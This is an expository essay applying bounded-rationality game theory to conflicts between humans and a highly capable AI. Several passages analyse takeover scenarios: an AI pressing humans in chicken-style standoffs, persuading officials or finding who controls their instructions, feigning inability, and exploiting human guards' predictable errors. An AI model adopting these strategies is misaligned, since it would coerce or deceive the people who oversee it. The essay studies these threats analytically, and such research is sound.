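Suppose an ideal player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma faces one of two machines. One always cooperates. The other cooperates until its opponent defects once, and then defects for ever. The two look identical until somebody defects. If the ideal player never defects, it averages 3 against the unconditional cooperator, when it could have had 4. If it does defect to find out, it averages 1 against the vengeful machine, when it could have had 3. No single strategy is best against both, however well the player reasons.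 With connected machines, the player can undo the damage from any experiment. (The machine that always dares is connected, since it has only one state.)

Fortnow and Whang dropped the condition and required only that the stronger player eventually play as well as anyone could after the same opening moves. An unrestricted player can do this against every finite automaton, but in the prisoner's dilemma it may need an enormous number of rounds.

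The proof uses a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent has played one particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 31 states, the combination can be 30 moves long. Any strategy the opponent uses will still have missed at least one combination after 2³⁰ rounds, or about 34 years at one round per second. Until the opponent finds the combination, it gets at most 1 per round, compared with 4 afterwards. Better reasoning doesn't help, because nothing in the machine's behaviour hints at the combination.

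In matching pennies, the number of rounds needed grows far more slowly with the size of the machine. The opponent can win 1 in any round, whatever the machine does, so the machine cannot withhold that reward.

Fortnow and Whang also considered a more capable weak player, any program that computes each move in a moderate amount of time. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program can repeatedly bring every other program's average payoff back to 2.5 or less. It goes through a list of all programs and defects for a long stretch whenever one of them would have made the move the opponent actually made. A strategy that gets 4 exists, but no computer can carry it out. Since an AI is a program, no AI of any size could match that strategy in this game.

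### How much larger the stronger player must be

No real opponent has unlimited computation, so Ben-Porath studied games in which both players are automata and one is larger. In matching pennies, if the smaller automaton has n states and the larger has any fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰, the larger one loses its advantage as n grows because its average payoff approaches 0. It has to be exponentially larger to profit reliably.

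The smaller player protects itself by choosing its machine at random. Before the game it tosses a coin n times, and its machine then plays the results in order, over and over. During one pass through the list, the larger machine's moves depend only on its state at the start of the pass and the tosses played since. From any given starting state, it has an even chance of predicting each toss, and its chance of predicting much more than half the list shrinks exponentially with n. The larger machine therefore needs a number of states exponential in n before it is likely to have one from which it predicts the list well.

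*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives tighter bounds on how large a machine must be to beat every n-state machine in matching pennies, winning every round from some point on. It needs at least about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times some power of n is enough. Ben-Porath's method takes 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ⁺² states because it identifies the opponent's whole machine. Makarov's machine needs fewer because, to win every round, it only has to identify how the opponent behaves after losing. For n = 10, Makarov's proofs imply that 990 states are necessary and about 900 million are enough, while Ben-Porath's method would take about 10²⁵.

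Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* extends the exponential bound to every two-player zero-sum game. If the smaller player has k actions, a larger player whose machine has somewhat more than kⁿ states can reduce the smaller player's payoff almost to its security level, provided that the larger player chooses its machine at random.

These results make the weaker side look safer than it is, because the number of states is a misleading measure of size. A computer with b bits of memory can be in 2ᵇ different states, so an exponential advantage in states may be only a small advantage in memory. Suppose a person generates a million coin tosses and plays them in a loop. An opponent that learned them all on the first pass would win every round after that. It would need more than 2 to the power of a million states, but only about 125 kilobytes of memory, less than a typical photograph.

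The list protects the person completely during the first pass. Neyman conjectures that in a game of T rounds, a player with many more than T/log T states is roughly safe even from an unrestricted opponent, while a player with far fewer gets little more than its security level.

The weaker side can defend itself with much less computation by randomising. Neyman remarks that the theory of zero-sum games becomes trivial if machines may randomise during play. A machine with a single state and a fair coin can then defend itself in matching pennies, as the guard with two doors could. Humans can randomise with coins or dice, so the most alarming results about automata in zero-sum games don't apply to us unless we fail to do so.

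### Cooperation between players who can't count

If both players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, backward induction from the last round implies that they should defect in every round. The argument depends on the players being able to keep track of the round.

Rubinstein uses a simpler game to show what happens if they can't. In each period, two players choose whether to stop or continue. If both continue, each earns 3 and the game goes on. If one stops, it gets 5, the other gets 0, and the game ends. If both stop, they get 1 each. In a game of at most 20 periods, ideal players stop at once, for the same reason as before. A machine needs t states to stop in period t, because it has to count that far, but it needs only one state to continue for ever. If neither player can count to 20, then continuing to the end is an equilibrium, and both get 60. (Stopping at once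 is still an equilibrium too.)

The same thing can happen if only one player has a limit on how far it can count. Suppose the weaker player can count to 18 at most, and the stronger has no limit. In one equilibrium, the weaker player never stops and the stronger one stops in period 20, so the weaker gets 57 and the stronger gets 62. The weaker player knows that it will lose the last period, but it would get only 56 by stopping in period 18, and less by stopping earlier.

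If the weaker player could count to 19, it would do better to stop in period 19, for a total of 59. The stronger player would foresee this and stop in period 18, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier period, back to the first. In the only equilibrium outcome, both players get 1. The one extra state leaves the weaker player 56 points worse off and the stronger player 61 points worse off.

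In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can survive even if the players have more than enough states to count the rounds. Halpern summarises two results for a game of T rounds with the payoffs used above, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round. Neyman proved in 1985 that if T is large enough and both players have between the kth root of T and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 3 − 1/k. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1994 that only one player has to be limited. If that player has fewer than 2ᶜᵀ states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), a long enough game has an equilibrium with an average payoff above 3 − ε. If both players have at least 2ᵀ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

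The second result requires only one side to be limited, as might be the case between a human and an AI, but it permits that side little memory. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 2⁷⁶ states, or 76 bits, roughly enough to store a nine-letter word. A person with a notebook easily exceeds it. Above that limit, the theorem neither guarantees cooperation nor rules it out.

According to Rubinstein, players in Neyman's equilibrium spend the opening rounds sending each other messages coded as sequences of cooperation and defection, and each has to repeat the message it receives. A machine that can answer every possible message has no states left to count to the last round. If a machine gets the reply wrong, both players defect from then on. Rubinstein finds this use of actions artificial. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such an equilibrium "exhausts" the machine with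 a needlessly complex pattern and would collapse if players sometimes misread each other's moves.

Rubinstein also doubts that limited memory explains why people cooperate in such games. He thinks people with plenty of time and talent would not stop even a short version of his game at once, because proof by induction isn't part of ordinary human reasoning. In the centipede experiments, people who could easily count to four or six still passed, which supports his view.

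### When computing has a price

A fixed limit on memory is a crude assumption, because real players can usually think harder if they are willing to use more resources. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a general framework in which each player chooses a program to play for it. The player's payoff is what the program wins minus a penalty for the computation it uses. This penalty may depend on the input and on the programs that the other players have chosen.

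Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, discount a player's payoff for the time it spends computing. If a player takes t computing steps to act, its payoff is multiplied by (1 − δ)ᵗ. A faster computer lowers the discount per step, δ, so in this model it has the same effect as patience. In their example, both players' payoffs halve every second, but one player's computer performs a million operations per second and the other's performs a trillion.

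Suppose a prize goes to whoever solves a problem that takes a trillion steps, and the prize loses half its value every second. The player with the faster computer solves the problem in one second and gets half the original value. The other player would need eleven and a half days, and the prize would have halved about a million times by then. The slower player would do better not to try, even though it may understand the problem just as well.

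A player with a slow computer can still win if it gets to choose the problem. In the factoring game, Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. With unlimited computation, Bob always wins. Fortnow and Santhanam proved that when payoffs shrink with the time spent computing, the result depends on how hard factoring is. Bob wins if there is a fast factoring method that works on average. Otherwise, the game has equilibria in which Alice gets the large payoff, as long as Bob's speed advantage isn't too extreme. Alice only has to multiply two large primes, while Bob has to recover them from the product. Internet security relies on similar imbalances. They can protect a weak reasoner from a strong one only as long as the problem is hard, and the stronger reasoner is more likely to find a fast method if one exists.

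#### Losing by becoming better at computing

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) shows that a player can lose by becoming better at computing. Its example is another version of chicken, in which two players have the same large number to factor. A player who factors it gets 1, a player who leaves the work to the other gets 3, and both lose 10 if neither does it.

Suppose player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, and player 2 has a quantum computer that can. Player 2 has to factor it, so player 1 gets 3. If player 1 also receives a quantum computer, the game has three equilibria. Player 1 still gets 3 in one of them, but only 1 in the other two. Its worst-case payoff therefore falls from 3 to 1, and Seeman concludes that player 1 would refuse the quantum computer.

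In another of Seeman's examples the loss is certain. Player 1 chooses between two plans, and player 2 chooses left or right:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses plan A** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Player 1 uses plan B** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Plan B is better for player 1 whether player 2 goes left or right, so player 2 goes left and player 1 gets 3. Suppose plan A takes a lot of computing, and the amount this subtracts from player 1's payoff falls by 2. Plan A now gives player 1 4 if player 2 goes left and 0 if player 2 goes right, which makes it the dominant strategy. Player 2 therefore goes right, and player 1 gets 0. Player 1 ends up worse off even though none of its possible payoffs fell, because player 2 no longer has to worry about plan B.

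Seeman proves that in zero-sum games, and in any two-player game where the payoffs always add up to the same total, a player whose payoffs improve never does worse in equilibrium. Better advisers and faster computers therefore never hurt the weaker side in a pure contest, but in a standoff like chicken they can hurt it by removing an excuse for not giving way.

Seeman adds that people may pretend to be less able than they are so that others expect less of them. A capable AI could do the same, and the humans bargaining with it would struggle to tell whether its inability was real.

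### Can humans use the strength of weakness?

Schelling argued that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because a party that can't give way leaves the other side to make the concession. In a game of chicken, a driver who rips out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. The same reasoning might seem to apply to humans bargaining with an AI that reasons far better than they do, since the AI would see that they were too limited to back down and would give way.

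But the daring machine's opponent swerves because the machine visibly can't adapt, not because it reasons badly. The machine would be just as strong if a genius had built it. Humans have roughly the opposite combination of traits, since they calculate poorly but change their minds easily when things go badly.

The theory excludes that kind of change. Rubinstein notes that a player in these models can't alter its machine once play has begun, and that the model would be quite uninteresting if it could. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, point out that real players may not know each other's computing power, and may increase their own if they find it worthwhile. A government that was losing a standoff would call in experts, buy computing power or replace its negotiators. Each of these steps would probably improve its decisions, but would also be evidence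 that it could still change its position.

An AI that knew this would ask how much harm people would bear before giving in. In the chicken game with mild discounting, they had to be willing to bear at least 138 crashes. If each crash were a blackout or a financial panic, few governments could hold out that long, and voters would demand a settlement long before then.

The theory also gives the stronger player many rounds to discover that the machine won't swerve, but an attempted takeover might happen only once. If chicken is played once with the payoffs above, and the AI thinks the humans will dare with probability q, it expects 4(1 − q) from daring and 3(1 − q) + q from swerving, so it swerves only if q is above one half. The humans would have to convince it beforehand that they were more likely than not to accept disaster, and a threat that nobody has ever carried out may not convince it.

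People can also be persuaded, unlike automata such as the one-state machine, which responds to nothing. An official with authority to back down will hear arguments, offers and flattery, so an AI that can out-persuade debate champions might get a concession without a crash. It could also look for whoever has the power to change the official's instructions.

#### Rules that people can't easily change

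The closest human equivalent of an automaton is an institution that follows fixed rules. In Hernández and Solan's motivating example, employers can think as hard as they like when training salespeople and buyers, who then just follow their training when they meet. A law that forbids officials to make a certain concession works the same way, as does equipment that cuts the power to a data centre unless several people regularly renew their approval. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2013) study the related advantage of following rules of thumb across many different situations when an opponent may observe this.

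Such rules seem to be the best case for applying Gilboa and Samet's result to humans, though they don't rely on human weakness. People would have to design them well, foresee the situations in which they would apply, and resist making exceptions. But in a zero-sum contest, a better reasoner can exploit a fixed, visible rule, so officials would want to be rigid about concessions and unpredictable about inspections.

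An AI could use the same device by building a simple machine and letting it take over. A weak reasoner can't turn itself into a strong one whenever that would be useful. The AI might also see the need sooner and commit first, in which case the humans would do best to swerve. It might still be held back because humans would have to understand the machine and believe that the AI couldn't override it.

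Present systems may be rigid without having planned it. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds, so nobody could teach it to make better offers by refusing bad ones. A person who knew this and cared only about points would sensibly treat its behaviour as fixed and choose the best reply. The researchers' setup had put it in the position of the daring machine. Developers who can retrain a model or give it a memory can take that position away, at least while they control it.

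The danger is greatest when both sides try to commit at the same time. A machine that always dares gets 4 against an opponent that adapts, but 0 against another machine that always dares. If humans and an AI each installed such a machine before learning what the other had done, they would crash in every round, however well either side reasoned afterwards.

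## Models of noisy, shallow and unaware players

The machines in that standoff carry out their instructions perfectly, but people make mistakes. A driver may mean to swerve but react too late, stop thinking about the other driver too soon, or fail to notice a side road that would have avoided the standoff. Game theorists model each of these mistakes. In quantal response models, players choose noisily; in level-k models, they stop reasoning after a few steps; and in models of unawareness and misperception, they reason about the wrong game. An analyst can give the two sides different settings in any of these models, and so represent a fallible human and a nearly ideal AI in the same calculation.

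### Noisy choices

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model in which people choose better actions more often, but not always. The usual version gives an action a the probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / [exp(λU(a)) + exp(λU(b)) + …],

where U is the expected payoff of each available action and λ is the player's *precision*. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large λ nearly always chooses the best response. If there are only two actions and one is better by x, the player chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λx)), so expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

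In a quantal response *equilibrium*, players also know how often the others make mistakes and take this into account, which can have much larger effects than the mistakes alone. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount within a fixed range. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named it gets a bonus. The Nash equilibrium doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, but people name lower amounts when it is larger. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) explains that a player who names the higher amount forgoes more money when the bonus is larger, so people do this less often, which gives their opponents a reason to go lower too.

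#### A precise AI and a noisy human

In the state-of-nature game of Salib and Goldstein (2026), attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so a perfectly precise AI attacks. Humans then get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring the AI. If their precision is 0.001, they attack with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73.1%. The AI's expected payoff is then 0.731 × 1,000 + 0.269 × 5,000, or about 2,076, and the humans' is about 731.

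| Human precision λ | Chance that humans attack | AI's expected payoff | Humans' expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3,000 | 500 |
| 0.0005 | 62% | 2,510 | 622 |
| 0.001 | 73% | 2,076 | 731 |
| 0.002 | 88% | 1,477 | 881 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 1,027 | 993 |
| No mistakes | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The AI would attack in every row, so the humans' errors change its payoff but not its choice. If the AI were as noisy as the humans, with λ = 0.001 on both sides, each side would attack about 77% of the time and expect about 1,629 points. Making only the AI perfectly precise lowers the humans' expected payoff by about 900 points and raises the AI's by about 450.

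Humans do slightly better in this game if they underestimate the AI. If they think it chooses by tossing a coin, they expect 3,000 from attacking and 1,500 from ignoring it, so they attack 82% of the time and average 818. This mistaken belief helps because it makes attacking, the correct action, look even better than it is.

The scale of the payoffs affects how noisy players behave. Salib and Goldstein's claim that only the relationship between the payoffs matters, not their exact values, is true for players who always choose the best action, but not for noisy ones. If we divided every payoff in the table by 1,000 and left λ at 0.001, humans would attack only 50.02% of the time. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that changing the scale of the payoffs changes the fitted λ by the inverse factor. A precision of 0.001 can therefore be interpreted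 only if the payoff scale is known.

#### Estimating precision

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose 100 people choose between two actions that differ by 1,000 points, and 73 choose the better one. The best estimate is ln(73/27)/1,000, or about 0.001. With many games, a computer searches for the λ that best fits all the choices.

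Estimates of λ are hard to compare across studies. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that λ = 1.05 best fits a set of experiments on games with two actions per player. Rogers and colleagues got 0.10 when they fitted one λ to 17 other games. The payoffs were in different units, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the players in the first set of experiments were ten times as careful.

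The simplest way to make one side more skilled is to give it a higher value of the precision parameter λ. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) reports that earlier researchers proposed separate values for the two players after a shared one failed to fit asymmetric games. In a more general version by Rogers and colleagues, players differ in precision and know how it varies in the population. In another of their versions, each player can't imagine anyone whose precision is above some limit, which rises with the player's own precision.

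That second version improved on ordinary quantal response in 15 of the 17 games, though it had an extra parameter. Differences in precision hardly improved the fit for individual games when players had correct beliefs about each other. The 74 participants were students at two universities, so they probably differed much less from each other than a person would from a highly capable AI. Humans who couldn't imagine an opponent more precise than themselves would misjudge such an AI badly.

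A λ fitted to a language model's answers mixes the model's preferences between actions with its sampling temperature, which a developer can change to make the answers more or less random. This makes the estimate an unreliable setting for the AI. For the same reason, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* doesn't compare its estimates with those for people.

### Shallow reasoning

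Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people correctly predict each other's behaviour, including each other's mistakes. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, perhaps at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran a game in which 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever was closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 German marks, about $13. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because if everyone chose the same higher number, each player would do better by going lower.

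If level-0 players average 50, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. In the first round of Nagel's four sessions with this version, the average guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Nearly half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 answer, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Two-thirds of the average was about 24.5, so someone who expected equilibrium play and chose 0 would have lost.

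An ideal player who knew these results and joined 15 such people would choose about 24, slightly below 24.5 because the player's own guess lowers the average. If 15 ideal players joined instead, and each knew the other 14 were ideal, they would all choose about 18. So the best guess depends on how many of the other players reason well.

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell towards 0, but people didn't seem to be reasoning more deeply. They still most often reasoned about two steps beyond a starting point, but that point was now the previous round's average instead of 50. An AI that relied on first-round behaviour would soon guess too high.

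#### More steps can make an AI worse

In the guessing game, it would be a mistake to model a highly capable AI as a level-10 player, because a level-10 player assumes that everyone else is at level 9. It would guess 0.9 and lose to people who reasoned for two steps.

A *cognitive hierarchy* model avoids this by letting each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(k) is the share of players at level k, a level-k player thinks that the share at a lower level h is

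f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

Researchers often assume that f follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ)/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. They then estimate τ by maximum likelihood, as they would λ. In the guessing game, τ of about 1.1 reproduces Nagel's average. With that value, the two models give these guesses:

| Level | Expects only the level below | Expects all lower levels |
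|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 24.6 |

Extra steps bring a player closer to the best answer against real people in the right-hand column, but eventually take it further away in the middle column, much as a longer search made the chess engine worse at setting traps. Some researchers add a "worldly" type, who knows how people actually play and chooses the best response. This type seems the best way to model a near-ideal AI, with the humans given a low k or τ.

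Analysts can also combine shallow reasoning with noise. In the quantal cognitive hierarchy model defined in *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022), players take different numbers of reasoning steps and then make a noisy choice. *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020) reports that adding noise to models like level-k usually improves their predictions, though it requires one more parameter. It also notes that precision can differ between types of player.

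#### Total or limited war

In Goldstein's payoff table for two sides already at war, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side, but a rational side escalates if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to show restraint.

In a level-k model, the outcome depends almost entirely on level 0. Suppose the unthinking level-0 players on both sides show restraint 45% of the time. Level-1 players then escalate, level-2 players escalate because level 1 does, and so do all the higher levels. If level-0 players show restraint 55% of the time, everyone above them shows restraint too. In the cognitive hierarchy that reproduced Nagel's average, a third of people are at level 0, so this small change raises the overall rate of restraint from 15% to 85%. An AI that knew the overall rate would escalate in the first case and hold back in the second.

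No experiment has measured what people would expect of an unthinking AI in a war. If they imagined an obedient tool, they would expect it to limit the war and would do so themselves. An ideal AI that understood this would also limit the war, since its payoff is 0.4 for doing so and only 0.3 for exploiting their trust. The same trust would be disastrous for humans in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, where the AI does better by attacking humans who leave it alone.

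Noise can also prevent a limited war that both sides want. Suppose a limited war is worth 0.35 to each side instead of 0.4. An ideal AI then holds back only if it is more than 67% confident that the humans will too. Humans who are certain that the AI will hold back gain only 0.05 by holding back themselves, and with λ = 10 they do so only 62% of the time. The AI therefore escalates, and the humans do better to escalate too. Two ideal players could have kept the war limited with these payoffs.

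Quantal response can also help to choose between equilibria. If we start with players who choose at random and gradually raise λ, the equilibrium changes gradually too. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that in games like this one, with two actions each and two equilibria in which each player strictly prefers its choice, this path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. This supports using risk dominance to predict whether humans and AI would trade. But it doesn't choose between total and limited war in Goldstein's original table, because neither risk-dominates the other.

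### Missing and mistaken models of the game

The noisy and shallow players above know what the possible actions are. *Unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than being unsure whether it is true. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that, under mild assumptions, the standard models of knowledge can't represent unawareness. Later models therefore give each player their own description of the game, which may leave out some actions or events.

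Suppose the guard from the earlier example tosses a coin each night to decide which of two doors to watch, unaware that the building also has a skylight. The guard thinks an intruder has a 50% chance of getting in, but an intruder who uses the skylight always succeeds. A guard who knew about all three entrances could watch each with probability one-third and reduce the intruder's chance to 67%.

More formally, let A be the set of actions the opponent really has, and let B be the smaller set that a player has thought of. Unawareness can then cost the player as much as

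(security level calculated over B) − (what the same strategy guarantees over A).

If the guard's payoff from a break-in is −1, this is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. The coin protects the guard only if the two doors are the only ways in. Likewise, people defending against AI can calculate their security level perfectly and still have no protection from an attack they didn't think of.

A guard who suspects there are unknown entrances can still take useful precautions, such as putting an alarm on the safe. To do this, the guard needs to know what the intruder wants but not how the intruder will get in.

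Unawareness is difficult to measure from behaviour. A guard who never checks the skylight may not have thought of it, or may have decided that nobody would climb that high. An experimenter could mention the skylight and see whether the guard's behaviour changes. But mentioning it also suggests that it matters, so even a guard who had already thought of it might start checking.

#### Hypergames

Players can also disagree about which game they are in. The operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* in the 1970s to describe this. In the simplest kind, player 1 thinks the game is G₁, player 2 thinks it is G₂, and each chooses a strategy that is sensible in the game it thinks it is playing. The two strategies together determine what happens in the real game. More elaborate versions also model what each player thinks the other's game is.

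In the software licence game, suppose the vendor wrongly believes that its copy protection makes cheating impossible. In the vendor's game the consumer can only comply, so the vendor never inspects and expects a payoff of 0. The consumer knows that she can cheat and that the vendor doesn't realise it. She cheats and gets 10, while the vendor gets −10. The vendor calculated correctly from its false belief, but the outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game. To model asymmetric boundedness this way, we give the AI the real game and an accurate picture of the humans' game, and give the humans only their own.

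In a repeated game, the better-informed player may want to use its advantage sparingly. Suppose the consumer can gain 10 per round with a 10% chance each round that the vendor finds out, or 3 per round with a 1% chance, and gains nothing once the vendor knows. Her expected total gain is 100 from the larger fraud and 300 from the smaller one. Years of apparently normal behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that the vendor had understood the game correctly.

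#### Doing one's best within a wrong model

People do learn from experience, but they may interpret it through a model that can't be right. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe where such learning ends up. Each player considers a set of models and settles on those that fit what it sees best, then chooses the best action according to them. The best-fitting models minimise

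Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/M(y)],

where Q(y) is how often the player really sees outcome y, given how everyone behaves, and M(y) is how often the model says it should. The sum is zero if the model fits perfectly. If a player considers the true model and sees enough to tell it apart from the others, it will learn the truth. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' models are correct.

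Suppose the vendor has to inspect at least 10% of licences and believes that the consumer cheats at some fixed rate. In fact she can usually predict inspections, and cheats whenever she thinks none is coming. She fails to foresee 2% of inspections and is caught cheating in those, so the fixed rate that best fits the vendor's data is 2%. Extra inspections would raise the vendor's payoff only if the rate were above 20%, so it keeps to the minimum. It thinks its average payoff is −0.29, but the real figure is −9.11.

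This can last indefinitely if the vendor doesn't notice its losses in some other way. More inspections of the same kind won't help, because the consumer can anticipate those too. The vendor would have to consider a model in which the consumer's behaviour depends on whether an inspection is coming. An analyst can therefore represent a weaker reasoner by a set of models that excludes the true one, and a stronger reasoner by a set that includes it.

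*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this idea to attacks on computer networks. The paper gives the NotPetya attack of 2017 as an example of the harm a wrong model can do. Security researchers first thought NotPetya was a version of Petya, which encrypts files and demands a ransom, so many organisations treated it as ransomware. Its purpose was to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

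In a game studied by Hammar and colleagues, the attacker sees everything while the defender sees only security alerts. At each step the defender can leave the servers running or restore them, which removes the attacker but interrupts the service. Both sides start with probabilities for various models, which may all be wrong, and update them as evidence arrives. The researchers proved that both sides' beliefs converge to the best-fitting models. They also tested the defender on a simulated network of 64 servers, where it did better on several measures than Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system.

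This is encouraging for a defender whose model is only slightly wrong, such as one who has the right kind of attack in mind but misjudges how often it succeeds. It wouldn't help a defender who had left out that kind of attack entirely, because under Bayes' rule a model that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

### Defences planned against fallible attackers

Security planning is one of the few areas where people have used these models outside the laboratory. In a typical security game, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has studied the defences chooses where to strike. Researchers can estimate an attacker's precision from these choices. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) describes estimating it separately for each player, using the gates that player attacked over many rounds against an unchanged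 defence.

The guard in the earlier example loses 3 from a break-in on the left and 1 from a break-in on the right. If the intruder gains whatever the guard loses, then in equilibrium the guard watches the left door 75% of the time and loses 0.75 on average. If the intruder has a precision of 1, the guard can do better by watching the left door 88% of the time. The right door is then the intruder's better choice, but the noisy intruder still tries the left one 37% of the time, and the guard's average loss falls to 0.69.

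The guard may have misjudged the intruder. An ideal intruder would always try the right door, and the guard would lose 0.88. Planning for a noisy intruder reduces the guard's loss by 0.06 if the intruder is noisy but increases it by 0.13 if the intruder is ideal. The guard should prefer the equilibrium strategy unless at least two-thirds confident that the intruder is noisy.

In laboratory games, Yang and colleagues (2011) found that defences planned against quantal response attackers generally did better against people than defences planned against perfectly rational attackers. That same year, the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a system based on quantal response, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. Its evaluators compared the new patrols with earlier ones that people had planned, and asked a team of mock attackers to assess them. This evaluation is weaker evidence for quantal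 response than the laboratory games are, because the earlier patrols weren't based on an equilibrium, and the new ones might have been better simply because they were less predictable.

In all these cases the planner reasons better than the attacker, because it has a computer and data on past behaviour and the attacker is a person or small group. If humans were defending themselves against a near-ideal AI, the roles would be reversed, and a plan that relied on the attacker's mistakes would be dangerous. The research would be more useful to the AI than to them, since the AI could use the same methods to predict where human guards would make mistakes. Humans would do better to plan for an ideal attacker and allow for mistakes in carrying out their own plan.

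### How far to trust the settings

Laboratory estimates of precision don't carry over to large stakes in any simple way. Rogers and colleagues also had people play a betting game in which each point was worth one cent, and estimated λ at 0.23. If that estimate held at larger stakes, someone choosing between two actions that differed by a dollar would pick the worse one about once in ten billion decisions. People lose dollars through carelessness far more often than that. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, cite centipede experiments with potential payoffs of thousands of dollars. People took the money sooner than with small stakes, but most first players still didn't take it immediately.

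The betting game also bears on whether both sides of a war can be overconfident. There are four equally likely states, and each player gets partial information about which one is real. If both agree to bet, their payoffs are as follows, and otherwise each can expect 36:

| State | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

Player 1 learns whether the state is in the top half of the table (A or B) or the bottom half (C or D). Player 2 learns whether it is A, D, or one of B and C. Player 2 refuses to bet in state A. So when player 1 knows the state is A or B, a bet can go ahead only in B, where player 1 loses, and player 1 should refuse too. By the same reasoning, player 2 should then refuse when they know the state is B or C, and player 1 should refuse when they know it is C or D. Two rational players who understood this would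 never bet against each other.

In the experiment, player 2 made the right choice about 95% of the time when the state was A or D, where choosing correctly requires no reasoning about the other player. But when the state was B or C, player 2 mistakenly agreed to bet about 45% of the time. This is evidence against relying on Fey and Ramsay's argument that each side in a war should learn from the other's willingness to fight. However, the mistake cost less than a cent on average, and people might think harder about a war.

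The best-fitting parameters also vary between games. When Rogers and colleagues fitted λ separately to each of their 17 games, the estimates ranged from 0.03 to about 1, and in two games Nash equilibrium fitted best. The cognitive hierarchy model was even less stable. Its improvement over random guessing fell from 226 units of log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, when τ was fitted to each game separately, to 90 when a single τ was used for all the games. The same change reduced quantal response's improvement from 195 to 137. So a τ estimated from guessing games may be a poor guide to how deeply a government would reason in a war.

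Haile and colleagues raised a more basic objection to quantal response models, which assume that players see each payoff with a random error added. They proved that if those errors can follow any distribution with an average of zero, the model can fit any behaviour in any game with simultaneous moves. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. A player sees the second payoff correctly, but overestimates the first by 2 in 90% of cases and underestimates it by 18 in the other 10%. The errors average zero, yet the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

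Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, a player with two actions must choose the better one at least half the time, and an experiment can show whether this is false. The test is stricter if one λ has to fit several games. This answers the objection for laboratory research, where researchers have thousands of choices from many games. But there are no such data for a conflict between humans and AI, so an analyst can choose λ freely and get any rate of human attack between 50% and 100% in Salib and Goldstein's game.

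It's also unclear whose precision to use. The calculation with λ = 0.001 treats humanity as one person who attacks 73% of the time. If 11 officials with this precision voted independently and the majority decided, they would attack about 95% of the time, and the AI's expected payoff would fall from 2,076 to about 1,190. A vote would help much less if the officials all relied on the same mistaken report. Some officials might also refuse to attack on principle, and a model that treated their refusal as noise would wrongly predict that higher stakes would make them attack.

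Quantal response seems most useful for decisions that people make many times, such as routine inspections, where analysts can estimate λ from records. A first conflict with an AI would be more like the first round of the guessing game, so level-k reasoning with a range of assumptions about level 0 is probably a better starting point. Neither model covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and raising λ or k only improves people's choices among the options they have in mind.

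## Shutdown and deference when the human makes mistakes

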